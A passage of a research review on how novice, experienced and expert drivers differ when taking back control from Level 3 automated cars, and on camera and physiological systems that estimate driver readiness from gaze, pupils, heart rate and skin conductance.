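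This makes it hard to tell whether a racing driver's behaviour comes from skill or from hurrying. In another of van Leeuwen's experiments, ordinary drivers under time pressure drove faster and handled the controls more like the racing drivers did. A fair test of expertise would have both groups drive at the same speed.

Everyday drivers use a point on the road ahead as a pivot, glancing away to mirrors, signs and other vehicles before returning to it. But Lappi reports that the little evidence on racing drivers suggests they keep their gaze very steady on a point far up the track and take in the rest with peripheral vision. Van Leeuwen found a more variable gaze in corners. The two descriptions may concern different parts of a lap, but Lappi stresses how little researchers have studied expert driving. Racing drivers also remember the track in detail, which lets them position the car for bends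 they cannot yet see. Drivers on a public road may remember the bends too, but memory cannot tell them where other cars will be.

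## How novice, experienced and expert drivers differ in a takeover

Experienced drivers are probably better than novices at anticipating hazards, but when a Level 3 car asks them to take over, they may have been reading and have only a few seconds to use that skill. A handful of experiments compare the two groups directly, nearly all of them in simulators. Experience seems to help drivers regain awareness and control the car smoothly, but it makes less difference to how soon they first steer or brake.

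### Regaining awareness

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, measured how early drivers must take over to anticipate a hazard as well as someone who has been driving all along. Some participants drove a simulator by hand throughout. For the others, the car drove itself for a minute or more while they did a task inside the car and were told not to look up. At a tone, they had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, such as a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

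Drivers who had been driving manually throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers who took over with four seconds' warning. Those who took over needed at least eight seconds to anticipate latent hazards as well as the manual drivers did. That is about three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis of 129 studies, so they could have been steering for several seconds before they were watching for danger as they normally would. If the same were true in the traffic jam, the woman with eight seconds' warning would regain full awareness at about the moment she reached the crash.

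The figure is approximate because the researchers tested six seconds and eight but nothing in between, so the true minimum could be anywhere above six. They also did not let the drivers look up, whereas real Level 3 drivers may glance at the road whenever they like, as some did in Gothenburg.

Everyone in the experiment was between 18 and 22. In *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016), Wright, Samuel and colleagues call this sample relatively inexperienced and argue that older drivers might need less time, since experienced drivers anticipate hazards better when driving by hand. The team tested this with middle-aged drivers and the same four warnings. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (2016) reports that the middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall and reached the level seen in manual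 driving sooner than the younger ones.

This is the most direct evidence that experience shortens the time a driver needs to regain awareness, but the two samples also differ in age by decades and appear to come from separate experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience. Both experiments also use hazard anticipation as a stand-in for situation awareness. A driver who looks at the parked van has probably understood that it may hide someone, but her glance does not show whether she would have slowed down.

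### Speed and quality

Researchers disagree about who counts as a novice. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a 2021 review, the most common dividing line is two years of driving, and researchers usually give no reason for it. Many experiments compare people who have driven for a year or less with people who have driven for four to 15 years, or with taxi drivers. A wide gap in experience makes a difference easier to find, but leaves unclear how much experience it takes for the difference to disappear. The review also describes a study by Olsen and colleagues, in which new drivers checked their mirrors and windows better after six months of driving alone, but still struggled in complex traffic and when they had another task, two difficulties that a takeover in a traffic jam combines.

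Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in simulated Level 3 takeovers with five or seven seconds' warning. Before some takeovers, the drivers did a visual search task on a screen. The two groups switched the automation off equally fast and did not differ significantly in takeover time or in minimum time to collision, a measure of how close a driver comes to hitting something. But the novices' evasive manoeuvres were considerably less stable, mainly in speed control. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, point out that the experienced drivers in this experiment had a lower peak deceleration, which suggests that they braked less abruptly or braked hard less often without need.

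The experienced drivers lost this advantage when they had been looking at the screen. The visual task made their control much less stable but hardly affected the novices', leaving the experienced drivers no steadier than the novices. Perhaps experienced drivers use what they see before the request, such as a queue forming ahead, and the screen task keeps them from seeing it. Or the novices may already have been so unsteady that another task could do little more harm. Either way, the result matters for Level 3 because the system lets drivers look away from the road, and those who do may gain little from their experience in the first seconds after the request.

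Neng Zhang and colleagues (2023) at RMIT University in Melbourne instead defined inexperienced drivers as those who had driven less than 20,000 kilometres. In the RMIT press release *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows*, Zhang reports that these drivers responded more slowly and less effectively, and that distance driven since licensing matters more than years since licensing.

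It is less clear that the inexperienced drivers in Melbourne were slower. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen and colleagues report that, in both this experiment and that of Chen and colleagues, novice and experienced drivers had similar takeover times but experienced drivers had better takeover quality. The two accounts of the Melbourne experiment may use different measures of time, since a driver can touch the controls promptly and still be slow to complete the manoeuvre.

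*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a moving-simulator test of 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers in two conflict scenarios, with either 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration than the novices. Drivers took over faster in the denser traffic, whereas Körber, Gold and colleagues had found that traffic slowed drivers by up to a second. Dai and colleagues suggest that driving cultures may explain the difference, but they did not compare drivers from different countries. They also sorted drivers' postures during the conflicts into four types and judged two dangerous, turning the wheel sharply and taking over with one hand, because these may leave the driver badly placed when the airbag opens.

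| Study | Groups | Where the more experienced drivers did better | Where they did no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Middle-aged, compared with ages 18 to 22 | Anticipating hidden hazards, and regaining awareness sooner | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 novice, 24 experienced | Stability, mainly of speed | Takeover time, closeness to a collision, stability after looking away |
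| RMIT | Under 20,000 km, compared with more | Effectiveness of the response | Possibly takeover time (accounts differ) |
| Dai and colleagues | 26 novice, 25 experienced | Lane position, sideways acceleration | – |

Experience therefore seems to affect the quality of a takeover more than how quickly drivers take over, but the experiments agree less on which aspect of quality it affects. Chen and colleagues found the difference mainly in speed control and hardly in steering, while Dai and colleagues found it in steering. The scenarios may explain this, because a scenario where drivers have to swerve round an obstacle tests their steering more than one where they can slow down behind it, which tests their braking. Neither experiment therefore shows that one skill always matters more.

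The finding on takeover times also needs caution, because these experiments could miss a modest difference. With 24 drivers in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 1.2 seconds if takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Several takeovers per driver would improve the odds, but an experiment could still easily miss a difference of half a second, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres.

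### Eyes, muscles and steering after the request

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, followed drivers second by second through a takeover instead of summarising it in one number, such as takeover time or peak braking force. They used a simulator at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and recorded drivers' eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering. The 15 participants played games, chatted or watched videos while the car drove in the middle of three lanes at 60, 80 or 100 kilometres an hour. When they heard a beep, they had to avoid an obstacle ahead, with four other vehicles nearby.

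The researchers divide the steering that followed into three stages. For about the first second, the drivers hardly steered. From about two to six seconds, they overshot, turning the wheel too far and then correcting. After about six seconds, their steering became stable. A driver in the overshoot stage has officially taken over, so an experiment that measured only takeover time would already have recorded a success.

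They also timed how long drivers took to recover different parts of normal driving:

| | 4 novices | 6 general drivers | 5 skilled drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from first steering to the end of scanning | 2.5–3.5 s | 1.5–2.5 s | 1–1.5 s |
| Time until the arm muscles settled | 9.3–10.8 s | 7.2–8.6 s | 5.8–7.2 s |
| Time until the drivers looked a normal distance ahead | 10.8–15.7 s | 8.2–13.7 s | 7.2–11.3 s |

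Drivers in every group began to steer before they had finished scanning the road and mirrors. Novices spent the longest steering while still scanning, and skilled drivers finished scanning sooner than novices at every speed and warning time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think this suggests that experienced drivers decide where to go after they have some understanding of the scene.

People tense opposing muscles together when they are nervous or need precision, which stiffens the arm. To measure this, the researchers divided the activity of the opposing muscle by the combined activity of both muscles. They counted drivers as settled when this ratio varied by no more than 10 per cent. The novices took three to four seconds longer to settle than the skilled drivers, which the researchers attribute to tension and excessive corrections.

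The scanning measure is harder to interpret. Scanning ends when the driver, after looking around, fixes her gaze on the road ahead. Drivers finished scanning sooner when the researchers shortened the warning, and the researchers suggested that drivers in such urgent cases may not have fully understood the scene. But when skilled drivers finished sooner, the researchers concluded that experience had helped them understand the scene faster. Without a separate test of what drivers had noticed, a short scan could mean either quick or incomplete understanding.

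The experiment is also very small. Four novices are too few to represent novices in general, and the researchers name the sample size as their main limitation. They label participants novice, general and skilled without giving years or kilometres of driving for each group. The warning is four or five seconds in their methods but six seconds in some of their results, which makes the timings hard to compare with those of other experiments. The order of the three groups is plausible, but the exact times deserve little weight.

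### Anticipation at Level 2

*Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, DeGuzman and Donmez) used an eye tracker and larger groups, but it studied Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road. It provides only indirect evidence on Level 3 takeovers, though unlike most takeover experiments it separates looking from acting. It compared 16 experienced drivers, who had held a full licence for more than eight years and driven over 20,000 kilometres in the past year, with 16 novices, who had held their licence for less than three years and driven under 10,000 kilometres in that year. The experienced drivers were also much older, at about 38 on average against 21.

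Participants supervised adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping in a simulator at the University of Toronto. Half of each group could also do a search task on a touchscreen, at their own pace and for a small bonus. Each of four drives ended with a traffic event that an observant driver could foresee. In one, a line of cars came up behind a slow tractor and braked one after another, so the driver could see the gaps closing before the car directly in front slowed. The automation could handle every event, but the drivers did not know this and had seen the cruise control fail in a practice drive.

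The experienced drivers more often acted before the event or got ready to, for example by hovering a finger over the button that switches the automation off. But they spent no more time than the novices looking at the cues, such as the tractor and the closing gaps, with or without the screen task. In earlier experiments with ordinary cars, experienced drivers looked at such cues more than novices did. One possible reason for the difference is that the automation freed novices from steering, leaving them more attention for the traffic, as He and colleagues had thought it might.

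Experienced drivers must then have understood more from what they saw. A novice and an experienced driver may both look at the tractor, but only the experienced driver may realise that the whole line of traffic is about to brake. This is an inference from two results, and each combination of experience and task had only eight drivers, so a real difference in gaze could have gone undetected. The screen task reduced both the time drivers spent looking at cues and their readiness to act, regardless of experience.

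### Driving assessors in real traffic jams

Even fewer studies have looked at experts in takeovers. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) invited professional assessors from the CBR, the Dutch driver-testing organisation, to use a simulated Level 3 system on real roads. The assessors train the people who examine learner drivers, and all drove more than 20,000 kilometres a year. Ten took part, and the researchers analysed data from the eight whose sound recordings had worked.

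Each assessor sat behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a Renault Espace while a hidden professional driver drove. A television screen in front showed the view through the windscreen, and two smaller screens replaced the side mirrors. In traffic jams below 60 kilometres an hour, the assessor could switch the system on by pressing two buttons on the wheel. An experimenter later triggered takeover requests for roadworks, tunnels or odd behaviour by other drivers, and sometimes at random. The requests were orange if non-urgent and red if urgent. The assessors had to think aloud throughout.

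The researchers told the assessors that they did not have to keep their hands on the wheel, their feet on the pedals or their eyes on the road. The assessors generally kept watching the traffic anyway, stayed physically ready and tried to foresee when they would have to step in. When a request came, they wanted to survey the surroundings at once and to know why the car had made it. They also stepped in early to keep traffic flowing. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, who used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, conclude that the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 blurs in practice, at least over short periods of use.

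The assessors' behaviour fits the suggestion by Merat and colleagues that drivers may have to keep monitoring a Level 3 system to stay receptive to its requests. But the assessors also had other reasons to monitor. They had to describe their thoughts aloud, which is hard to do while reading a magazine. The system followed only the main road, so they had to watch the navigation and take over at motorway exits. Some requests came without a visible cause. Watching traffic for other people's mistakes is also part of their job.

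Ordinary drivers in a similar experiment in Gothenburg, who also believed that a real car was driving itself, behaved very differently, looking at the road only 41 per cent of the time. The contrast could reflect expertise, but also the different instructions, the think-aloud task and the traffic. The Dutch experiment had no novices or eye tracker, and the assessors took over by pressing buttons and never controlled the car. As intended, it describes what experts think a good Level 3 user should do, but it provides no evidence that experts take over more safely.

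### From wider scanning to safer takeovers

Because experienced drivers tend to scan more widely when they drive by hand, it is tempting to conclude that they must be safer in a takeover. The argument has four steps:

1. Experienced drivers search the road more widely than novices in manual driving.
2. They also search more widely in the seconds after a takeover request.
3. Searching more widely gives them a better understanding of the traffic.
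4. Drivers who understand the traffic better take over more safely.

The meta-analysis by Robbins and Chapman supports the claim that experienced drivers search more widely from side to side than novices in manual driving, but its estimate is very uncertain. A large study by researchers at Harman found that experienced drivers spread their gaze over less of the scene.

There is hardly any evidence that experienced drivers keep their habit of searching widely after a takeover request. The skilled drivers in Nanjing finished scanning sooner, but the researchers did not report that they scanned more widely. At Level 2, the novice and experienced drivers in Toronto looked at the important cues equally. The situation may also override the habit. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study by Jia, Huang and Du, in which drivers mostly watched the road ahead during takeovers and often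 neglected their mirrors. In Gothenburg, most drivers looked first at the message on the instrument cluster, and a habit of searching widely is of little use while a driver is reading.

The photograph test in Delft also suggested that drivers can look widely without understanding what they see. In Toronto, the experienced drivers prepared for trouble more often than novices who had looked at the same things for about as long. Knowledge of how traffic develops seems to explain this difference better than how widely the drivers looked.

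Some evidence supports the last step, that drivers who understand the situation better take over more safely. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, drivers marked on a diagram, straight after the takeover, where they had seen other vehicles. Those who had avoided a collision scored higher than those who had not, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a crash could itself disturb a driver's memory of what came before. Liang, Kästle and colleagues found that drivers with better situation awareness responded faster to the request, particularly in reflexive actions such as taking hold of the wheel. But the quality of the takeover depended more on how much spare capacity the drivers felt they had than on their situation awareness. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the experienced drivers were steadier but stayed no further from a collision.

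Schnebelen and colleagues also gave their participants a computer test in which they steered a ball around a growing number of other moving balls. In earlier research on manual driving, people who did well on this test scanned the road more widely from side to side. The score did not help to predict who would crash, although high scorers should have crashed less if wide scanning made takeovers safer. A second test, in which people followed four moving balls among four others by eye, did not significantly help either. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that this second test resembles manual driving, in which drivers keep updating a picture of the situation they already have, whereas in a takeover they have to build that picture almost from nothing.

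A proper test would record the gaze of novice, experienced and expert drivers during Level 3 takeovers and relate it to how well each of them drove. Of the experiments above, only the one in Nanjing combines an eye tracker, Level 3 takeovers and groups with different experience, but it had only 15 drivers. Samuel and Wright's team tested one age group at a time. Chen and colleagues and Dai and colleagues compared experience groups but report how the car moved, not where drivers looked. The Toronto drivers received no takeover requests. At Porsche, Verschoor recorded the gaze of inexperienced and experienced drivers in manual driving, and the same people later took part in a takeover experiment. He proposed relating the two as future work, but when de Winter and colleagues compared the drives, they used following distance, lane changes and speed, not gaze.

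### Ability, driving style and familiarity

Drivers with equal experience also differ from one another, and these differences may matter more than years on the road. Schnebelen and colleagues tested this with 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 and a takeover hard enough for many to fail. Each driver read a scrolling text for six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 kilometres an hour. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Two faster vehicles were coming up in the left-hand lane. The first entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had about five seconds to notice it in the mirror.

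Fifty drivers collided, mostly with that first vehicle. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and then moved over behind both vehicles, and 22 merged between them. The drivers had also taken tests of memory, attention, planning and hand-eye coordination. The researchers considered 15 measures, including age, years holding a licence and annual mileage, and the model that best predicted who would avoid a collision used five of them.

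| One standard deviation more of | Odds of avoiding a collision multiplied by | Chance, starting from 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory (a sequence two squares longer) | 1.57 | 66% |
| Hand-eye coordination | 1.42 | 64% |
| Annual mileage (about 17,600 km) | 1.25 | 61% |
| Ability to ignore distracting symbols | 0.70 | 47% |
| Ability to stop an action already begun | 0.66 | 45% |

The last column applies each multiplier to a driver with the average 56 per cent chance of success. Working memory and coordination mattered more than mileage, and the model did not include age or years since licensing. Working memory plausibly helps a driver remember where the fast vehicle is after it has left the mirror. The harmful effect of self-control is more surprising. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people who are good at shutting out distractions either concentrated so well on the text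 that they were slow to leave it or treated the mirrors as a distraction. They could not check either explanation because they had no eye tracker.

These results are weaker than they look in the table. The model was right about 71 per cent of drivers, but predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right about 56 per cent. It correctly predicted 50 of the 63 successes but only 30 of the 50 collisions, which are the cases a carmaker would most want to foresee. The researchers also chose the model from 32,767 possible combinations, and a search that wide will find some patterns that are due to chance. They checked it by shuffling the data 10,000 times, but they shuffled only the five measures they had already selected, so the check did not account for the search. When tested individually, only two abilities differed significantly between the groups, and neither difference would have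 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The experiment also cannot show whether ability matters more than inexperience, because everyone in it had held a licence for at least two years and drove regularly. That left out new drivers, for whom experience probably matters most. In 2022, Peng and colleagues likewise found that drivers with better working memory kept the car steadier after a takeover, but only when they had no other task. When they had one, as the woman reading in the jam does, the ability to switch between activities mattered instead. Schnebelen and colleagues found no effect of switching ability, but the text in their experiment stopped before the takeover request. The abilities that help a driver may therefore depend on what she is doing when the tone sounds.

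Hazard perception, which is partly ability and partly experience, may also help explain why drivers differ in a takeover. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* compares drivers at high and lower risk of crashing. The researchers conclude that the high-risk drivers perceived hazards less well, and that designers should allow for differences in driving ability.

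De Winter and colleagues studied driving style, meaning how a person chooses to drive rather than how skilled they are. Their 38 participants, all Porsche employees aged 40 or under, first drove by hand in a motion simulator. They overtook lorries, followed another car and drove a course with bends and narrow stretches. Usually on a later day, they watched a comedy series while the car drove itself at 130 kilometres an hour, and took over six times at roadworks. How closely they followed and how quickly they changed lanes when driving by hand predicted how they behaved in the takeovers, even after the researchers controlled for driving experience.

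Drivers therefore seem to resume their usual habits when they take back control, and some apparent effects of experience may be effects of driving style. De Winter and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study of 20 drivers, in which the eight classed as aggressive braked less hard during a takeover than the other 12. Smooth braking can therefore come from either foresight or a willingness to leave less room. The Porsche experiment also cannot fully separate experience from age, because half its participants were 20 or younger.

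Practice with automation is a different kind of experience from years of manual driving. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people and found fewer unsafe ones, identified by long reaction times, among people who had changed control before and knew automated vehicles. That familiarity reduced mental workload when drivers chose to take over, but not when the car required it. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 drivers resumed control faster as they gained experience with a simulated automated system in real rush-hour traffic near San Francisco. A new driver who learned in an automated car may have more of this practice than someone with twenty years of manual driving. Experiments in which novices and experienced drivers each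 take over several times mix the two kinds of experience, because both groups learn to take over during the experiment.

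## Judging from the eyes whether a driver is ready

Working memory, mileage and driving style may all affect a takeover, but a car has no record of them. It can, however, monitor the driver. While the woman in the traffic jam reads, a camera near the steering wheel can film her face, and software can estimate whether she would take over well if the tone sounded now. If the software estimates that she would not, the car could prompt her to look up, or request the takeover earlier, as an adaptive time budget would. Regulators already make carmakers check that a Level 3 driver is available, but a driver who is awake and in her seat can still be too absorbed in an article to take over well.

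When people drive by hand, their steering and braking can show that they are distracted. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) points out that at Level 3 the system does both, so these signals usually return only after the driver has taken over. Before the takeover request, the car can judge readiness only from the driver's body, and the eyes are the easiest part to film.

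### From a film of the face to a verdict

A monitoring system typically works in five steps:

1. Software finds the face and eyes in each frame of video and estimates where they point. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the estimate consists of four angles, the horizontal and vertical direction of the head and of the eyes.
2. A calibration links each direction to an area, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the centre screen.
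3. The software summarises the glances over a time window, for example as the longest look away from the road in the past minute.
4. A model turns the summary into an estimate, such as the chance that the driver will brake too late.
5. A threshold turns the estimate into a verdict of ready or not ready.

In the past minute, the driver might have looked at the road three times, for a total of two seconds, and her longest look away might have lasted 25 seconds. If a model estimates a 30 per cent chance that she will take over late, the car will classify her as ready if the threshold is 40 per cent, but not if it is 20 per cent.

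Researchers build the model from takeovers they have already classed as good or bad, but they draw that line in different places. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) reviews a model by Braunagel and colleagues that used the driver's gaze, the non-driving task and the complexity of the traffic. Braunagel's team classed drivers as ready or not by how well they took over. Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, instead tried to identify drivers who would need more than four seconds to take over, the time that a United Nations regulation allows. Their participants were texting, drinking or watching the traffic when the request came. A model using gaze, age and a questionnaire about driving habits was right 77 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the drivers were slow.

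### Long looks away and late braking

*What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) provides early evidence that glances during automation predict the takeover. In Daimler's moving-base simulator, 89 drivers followed an SUV down a motorway for about 26 minutes while they typed text and searched the internet on the centre screen. After two easy takeovers, each with 12 seconds' warning, the SUV swerved at the last moment round a broken-down vehicle. The automated car requested a takeover and began to brake gently, which left the driver 4.9 to 6.6 seconds to avoid a collision. A line of cars filled the left lane, so the driver could only brake.

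Analysts coded video of the last minute before the takeover request, frame by frame. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without using their outcomes, then sorted the drivers into three groups by how often they looked at the screen and the length of their longest look away from the road. Zeeb and colleagues named the groups by the risk they expected from each.

| Averages for each group | High-risk (20 drivers) | Medium-risk (36) | Low-risk (33) |
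|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the screen in one minute | 2.2 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Longest look away from the road | 44 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| Share of the minute spent looking at the road | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Time from request to braking | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |

Forty-five per cent of the high-risk drivers collided, compared with 15 per cent of the low-risk drivers. But the groups did not differ significantly in how soon they first looked at the road (0.69 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (1.14 seconds). Zeeb and colleagues conclude that looking away for a long time delays drivers' understanding but not their movements. The collisions fit this view, because only two drivers hit the broken-down vehicle. All the others who collided hit cars in the left lane, presumably because they steered into it without checking.

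The experiment cannot show that the long glances caused the collisions, because drivers chose where and how long to look. Those who became absorbed in the screen may have differed in personality or driving style, which the researchers did not measure. The difference in collisions across the three groups also just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Even the low-risk group looked at the road little, perhaps because the researchers had encouraged everyone to do the tasks and nobody could get hurt in the simulator. Drivers on public roads in Gothenburg looked at the road 41 per cent of the time during automation.

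Glance habits were only partly stable. When Zeeb and colleagues sorted the drivers again using a minute of video from seven minutes earlier, 67 per cent fell into the same group, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance from the group sizes. A car therefore has to keep updating its estimate of a driver throughout the journey.

### Pupils, heart rate and skin

Later researchers added measures that an analyst cannot code by eye. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), Wan, Zeng and colleagues had 42 drivers watch videos or read news and send messages in a Level 3 simulator in Beijing, then asked them to take over with five seconds' warning. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers averaged pupil area, fixation duration and saccade duration over the five seconds before each request. They combined these averages into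 a single score meant to reflect situation awareness.

The score fell with a larger pupil, which the researchers took as a sign of high workload, and with longer fixations, which they took as a sign of difficulty in processing. It rose with longer saccades, which they took as a sign of better searching. They weighted the three measures with a statistical method that favours those that vary a lot and overlap little with the others. The weights were nearly equal, at 36, 31 and 33 per cent. This method does not check whether the measures reflect what a driver knows, and the researchers never tested their drivers' knowledge of the traffic. They say the score is not a direct measure of situation awareness.

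Drivers with higher scores took over faster, and the link was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues then trained seven kinds of model to sort takeovers by reaction time, using the score, the scenario, the task and the driver's age, gender and experience. The best model was right 81.8 per cent of the time, and the score contributed 29 per cent to its predictions, more than any other input. But the final test used only about 22 takeovers, of which the best model got 18 right and the next best 16. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 93 per cent. The researchers also split the takeovers at random and do not mention keeping each driver's takeovers together. If the same drivers appeared in training and testing, the model may partly have learned to recognise individuals.

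The only outcome measured was the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button. No takeover involved a hazard, so the model predicts how promptly a driver will respond but doesn't predict whether the response will be safe.

The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, looked for the best signals in a similar way in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023). In the study, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris in a Level 3 simulator until the system reached its limit. Researchers recorded their glances, pupils, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat under stress, and trained several kinds of model on the moments before each takeover. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted best. Windows of data lasting nine to 14 seconds worked best, with a peak at 11 seconds,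 so the five seconds Wan and colleagues used may be too short.

Skin conductance was the most important predictor and heart rate the second, both ahead of the eye measures. This may be partly because everyone was playing the same game, so they mostly looked in the same place and their gaze gave little information about how they differed. The ranking is also inconvenient for carmakers, because a camera can film the eyes from a distance, but measuring skin conductance takes a sensor on the skin, and a Level 3 driver's hands may be off the wheel. Wan and colleagues suggest that a smartwatch could supply heart data instead.

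Other researchers, including Wang and Gu, are more hopeful and conclude that prediction from video alone is feasible. Their collection, *ViE-Take*, contains recordings of drivers who watched short social media clips meant to stir their emotions before they took over. Four models trained on the collection predicted readiness, reaction time and takeover quality. Emotions affected takeovers in various ways, some the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

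#### Why the signals predict anything

Designers may not know what a model has detected, even when it predicts well. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues investigated this problem with 42 drivers, who each took over 21 times with ten seconds' warning. Before most requests, the drivers did a mental task aloud, such as counting back from 3,000 in threes or repeating numbers heard earlier. The researchers averaged gaze, pupil, heart, breathing and skin measures over the two minutes before each request. After each takeover, drivers rated their workload and their trust in the automation as it had been before the request.

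Wang and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how variables affect one another along several paths at once. None of the eye or body measures had a direct link to takeover time or quality. The links ran through workload and trust:

- Drivers with more active eyes, meaning more fixations and saccades and larger pupils, reported both more trust and more workload.
- Drivers with more workload took over later, but no worse.
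- Drivers with more trust took over later and more smoothly.

Wang and colleagues report a link between trust and takeover time in their results and conclusion, but deny it in one sentence of their discussion. They found no link between takeover time and takeover quality, which is another reason not to treat the fastest drivers as the most ready.

These paths are weak. A driver whose eyes were one standard deviation more active would take back control 0.056 standard deviations later than average. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, that is less than a tenth of a second. Trust and mental strain can both make the eyes more active. Only trust was linked to a smoother takeover, but a camera cannot distinguish between the two causes.

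The traffic may matter more than any of these signals. Azimi and colleagues had drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the task did, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian. A model that uses only the eyes therefore leaves out much of what determines the outcome, because two drivers with the same gaze could face takeovers of very different difficulty.

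### The order of the glances

Totals, such as the share of time a driver spends looking at the road, do not show the order of the glances. A Markov chain captures part of that order by giving the probability that a driver looking at one area will look at each other area next. To estimate each probability, the analyst counts how often the eyes move from the first area to the second and divides by the number of times they leave the first. The model assumes that the next glance depends only on where the driver is looking now.

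Suppose two drivers each glance eight times at the centre screen, eight times at the road and four times at a mirror.

| Eyes move | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| From screen to road | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| From screen to mirror | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| From road to mirror | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| From road to screen | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| From mirror to screen | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| From mirror to road | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

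Driver A always looks from the screen to the road, and her next glance is at a mirror half the time, so the chance of that sequence is 1.0 × 0.5, or 50 per cent. Driver B looks at the mirror only between the screen and the road. If the lane ahead is blocked, driver A is more likely than driver B to check a mirror after she knows why she needs it.

No summary of the totals would separate these two drivers. They have the same share of glances at each area, and so the same stationary entropy, 1.52 bits. Even their transition entropy is the same. With p(i) as the share of glances at area i, and p(j|i) as the probability of moving from i to j, it is:

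transition entropy = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) × log₂ p(j|i)

For each driver, one area takes 40 per cent of the glances, and the next glance from there is equally likely to go to either of two areas. After a glance at any other area, the driver's next area is certain. Both drivers therefore have an entropy of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. Entropy measures how predictable a glance pattern is, but not whether it is useful.

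Some researchers nevertheless use entropy to spot inattention. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) divides the driver's view into a grid of nine cells and labels a frame abnormal if its entropy is below the 10th percentile or above the 75th for that session. Because the thresholds come from the same session, this labels about 35 per cent of frames abnormal on a given measure, whether the driver is attentive or stares at a phone for the whole journey.

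Gonçalves (2022), in *Allocation of Visual Attention during Transition from Vehicle Automation*, used Markov chains to model the gaze of 29 drivers in the Leeds simulator. The drivers overtook 12 slower vehicles in each of three drives. In one drive they steered throughout, in another they had to switch off the automation each time they overtook, and in the third the car overtook by itself once they moved the indicator lever. Gonçalves divided the view into the centre of the road and the areas to the left of, right of, above and below it. He counted every gaze movement because software that detects fixations often misses short glances at a mirror.

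Before pulling out, drivers who had to switch off the automation looked from the road centre to the right, where the mirror for the overtaking lane is, less often than when they drove manually. They also moved their eyes more often between the left and the instrument cluster, which showed whether the automation was on. When the car overtook by itself, their eyes returned to the road centre less often. It is plausible that drivers check the mirror less just as they take control, and this fits the Gothenburg result, in which drivers looked down at the message. But with 20 possible eye movements, three phases of the manoeuvre and two comparisons, the analysis allowed 120 tests, of which about six would come out significant by chance.

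### Evidence that builds up until the driver acts

Markov chains describe how people look, but not when they act. For that, Gonçalves adapted an evidence-accumulation model, which psychologists use to explain how long simple decisions take. It treats a decision as a tank that fills until it reaches a mark. At each moment the level E rises by an amount that depends on where the driver is looking:

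E(now) = E(a moment ago) + d × v(area) + random noise

The driver acts when E reaches 1. The constant d sets the overall speed, and v, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the value of the area as a source of evidence. The model includes noise because the same person, looking at the same things, doesn't always act at the same time.

Gonçalves estimated d at 0.014, with 60 steps a second. Suppose v is 0.5 for the road ahead and 0.1 for the instrument cluster (both values are made up). Without noise, a driver who looks at the road throughout gains 0.007 at each step and acts after 143 steps, or 2.4 seconds. A driver who first reads a message on the cluster for one second gains only 0.084 while reading. She then needs another 131 steps on the road and acts after 3.2 seconds, 0.8 seconds later than the first driver.

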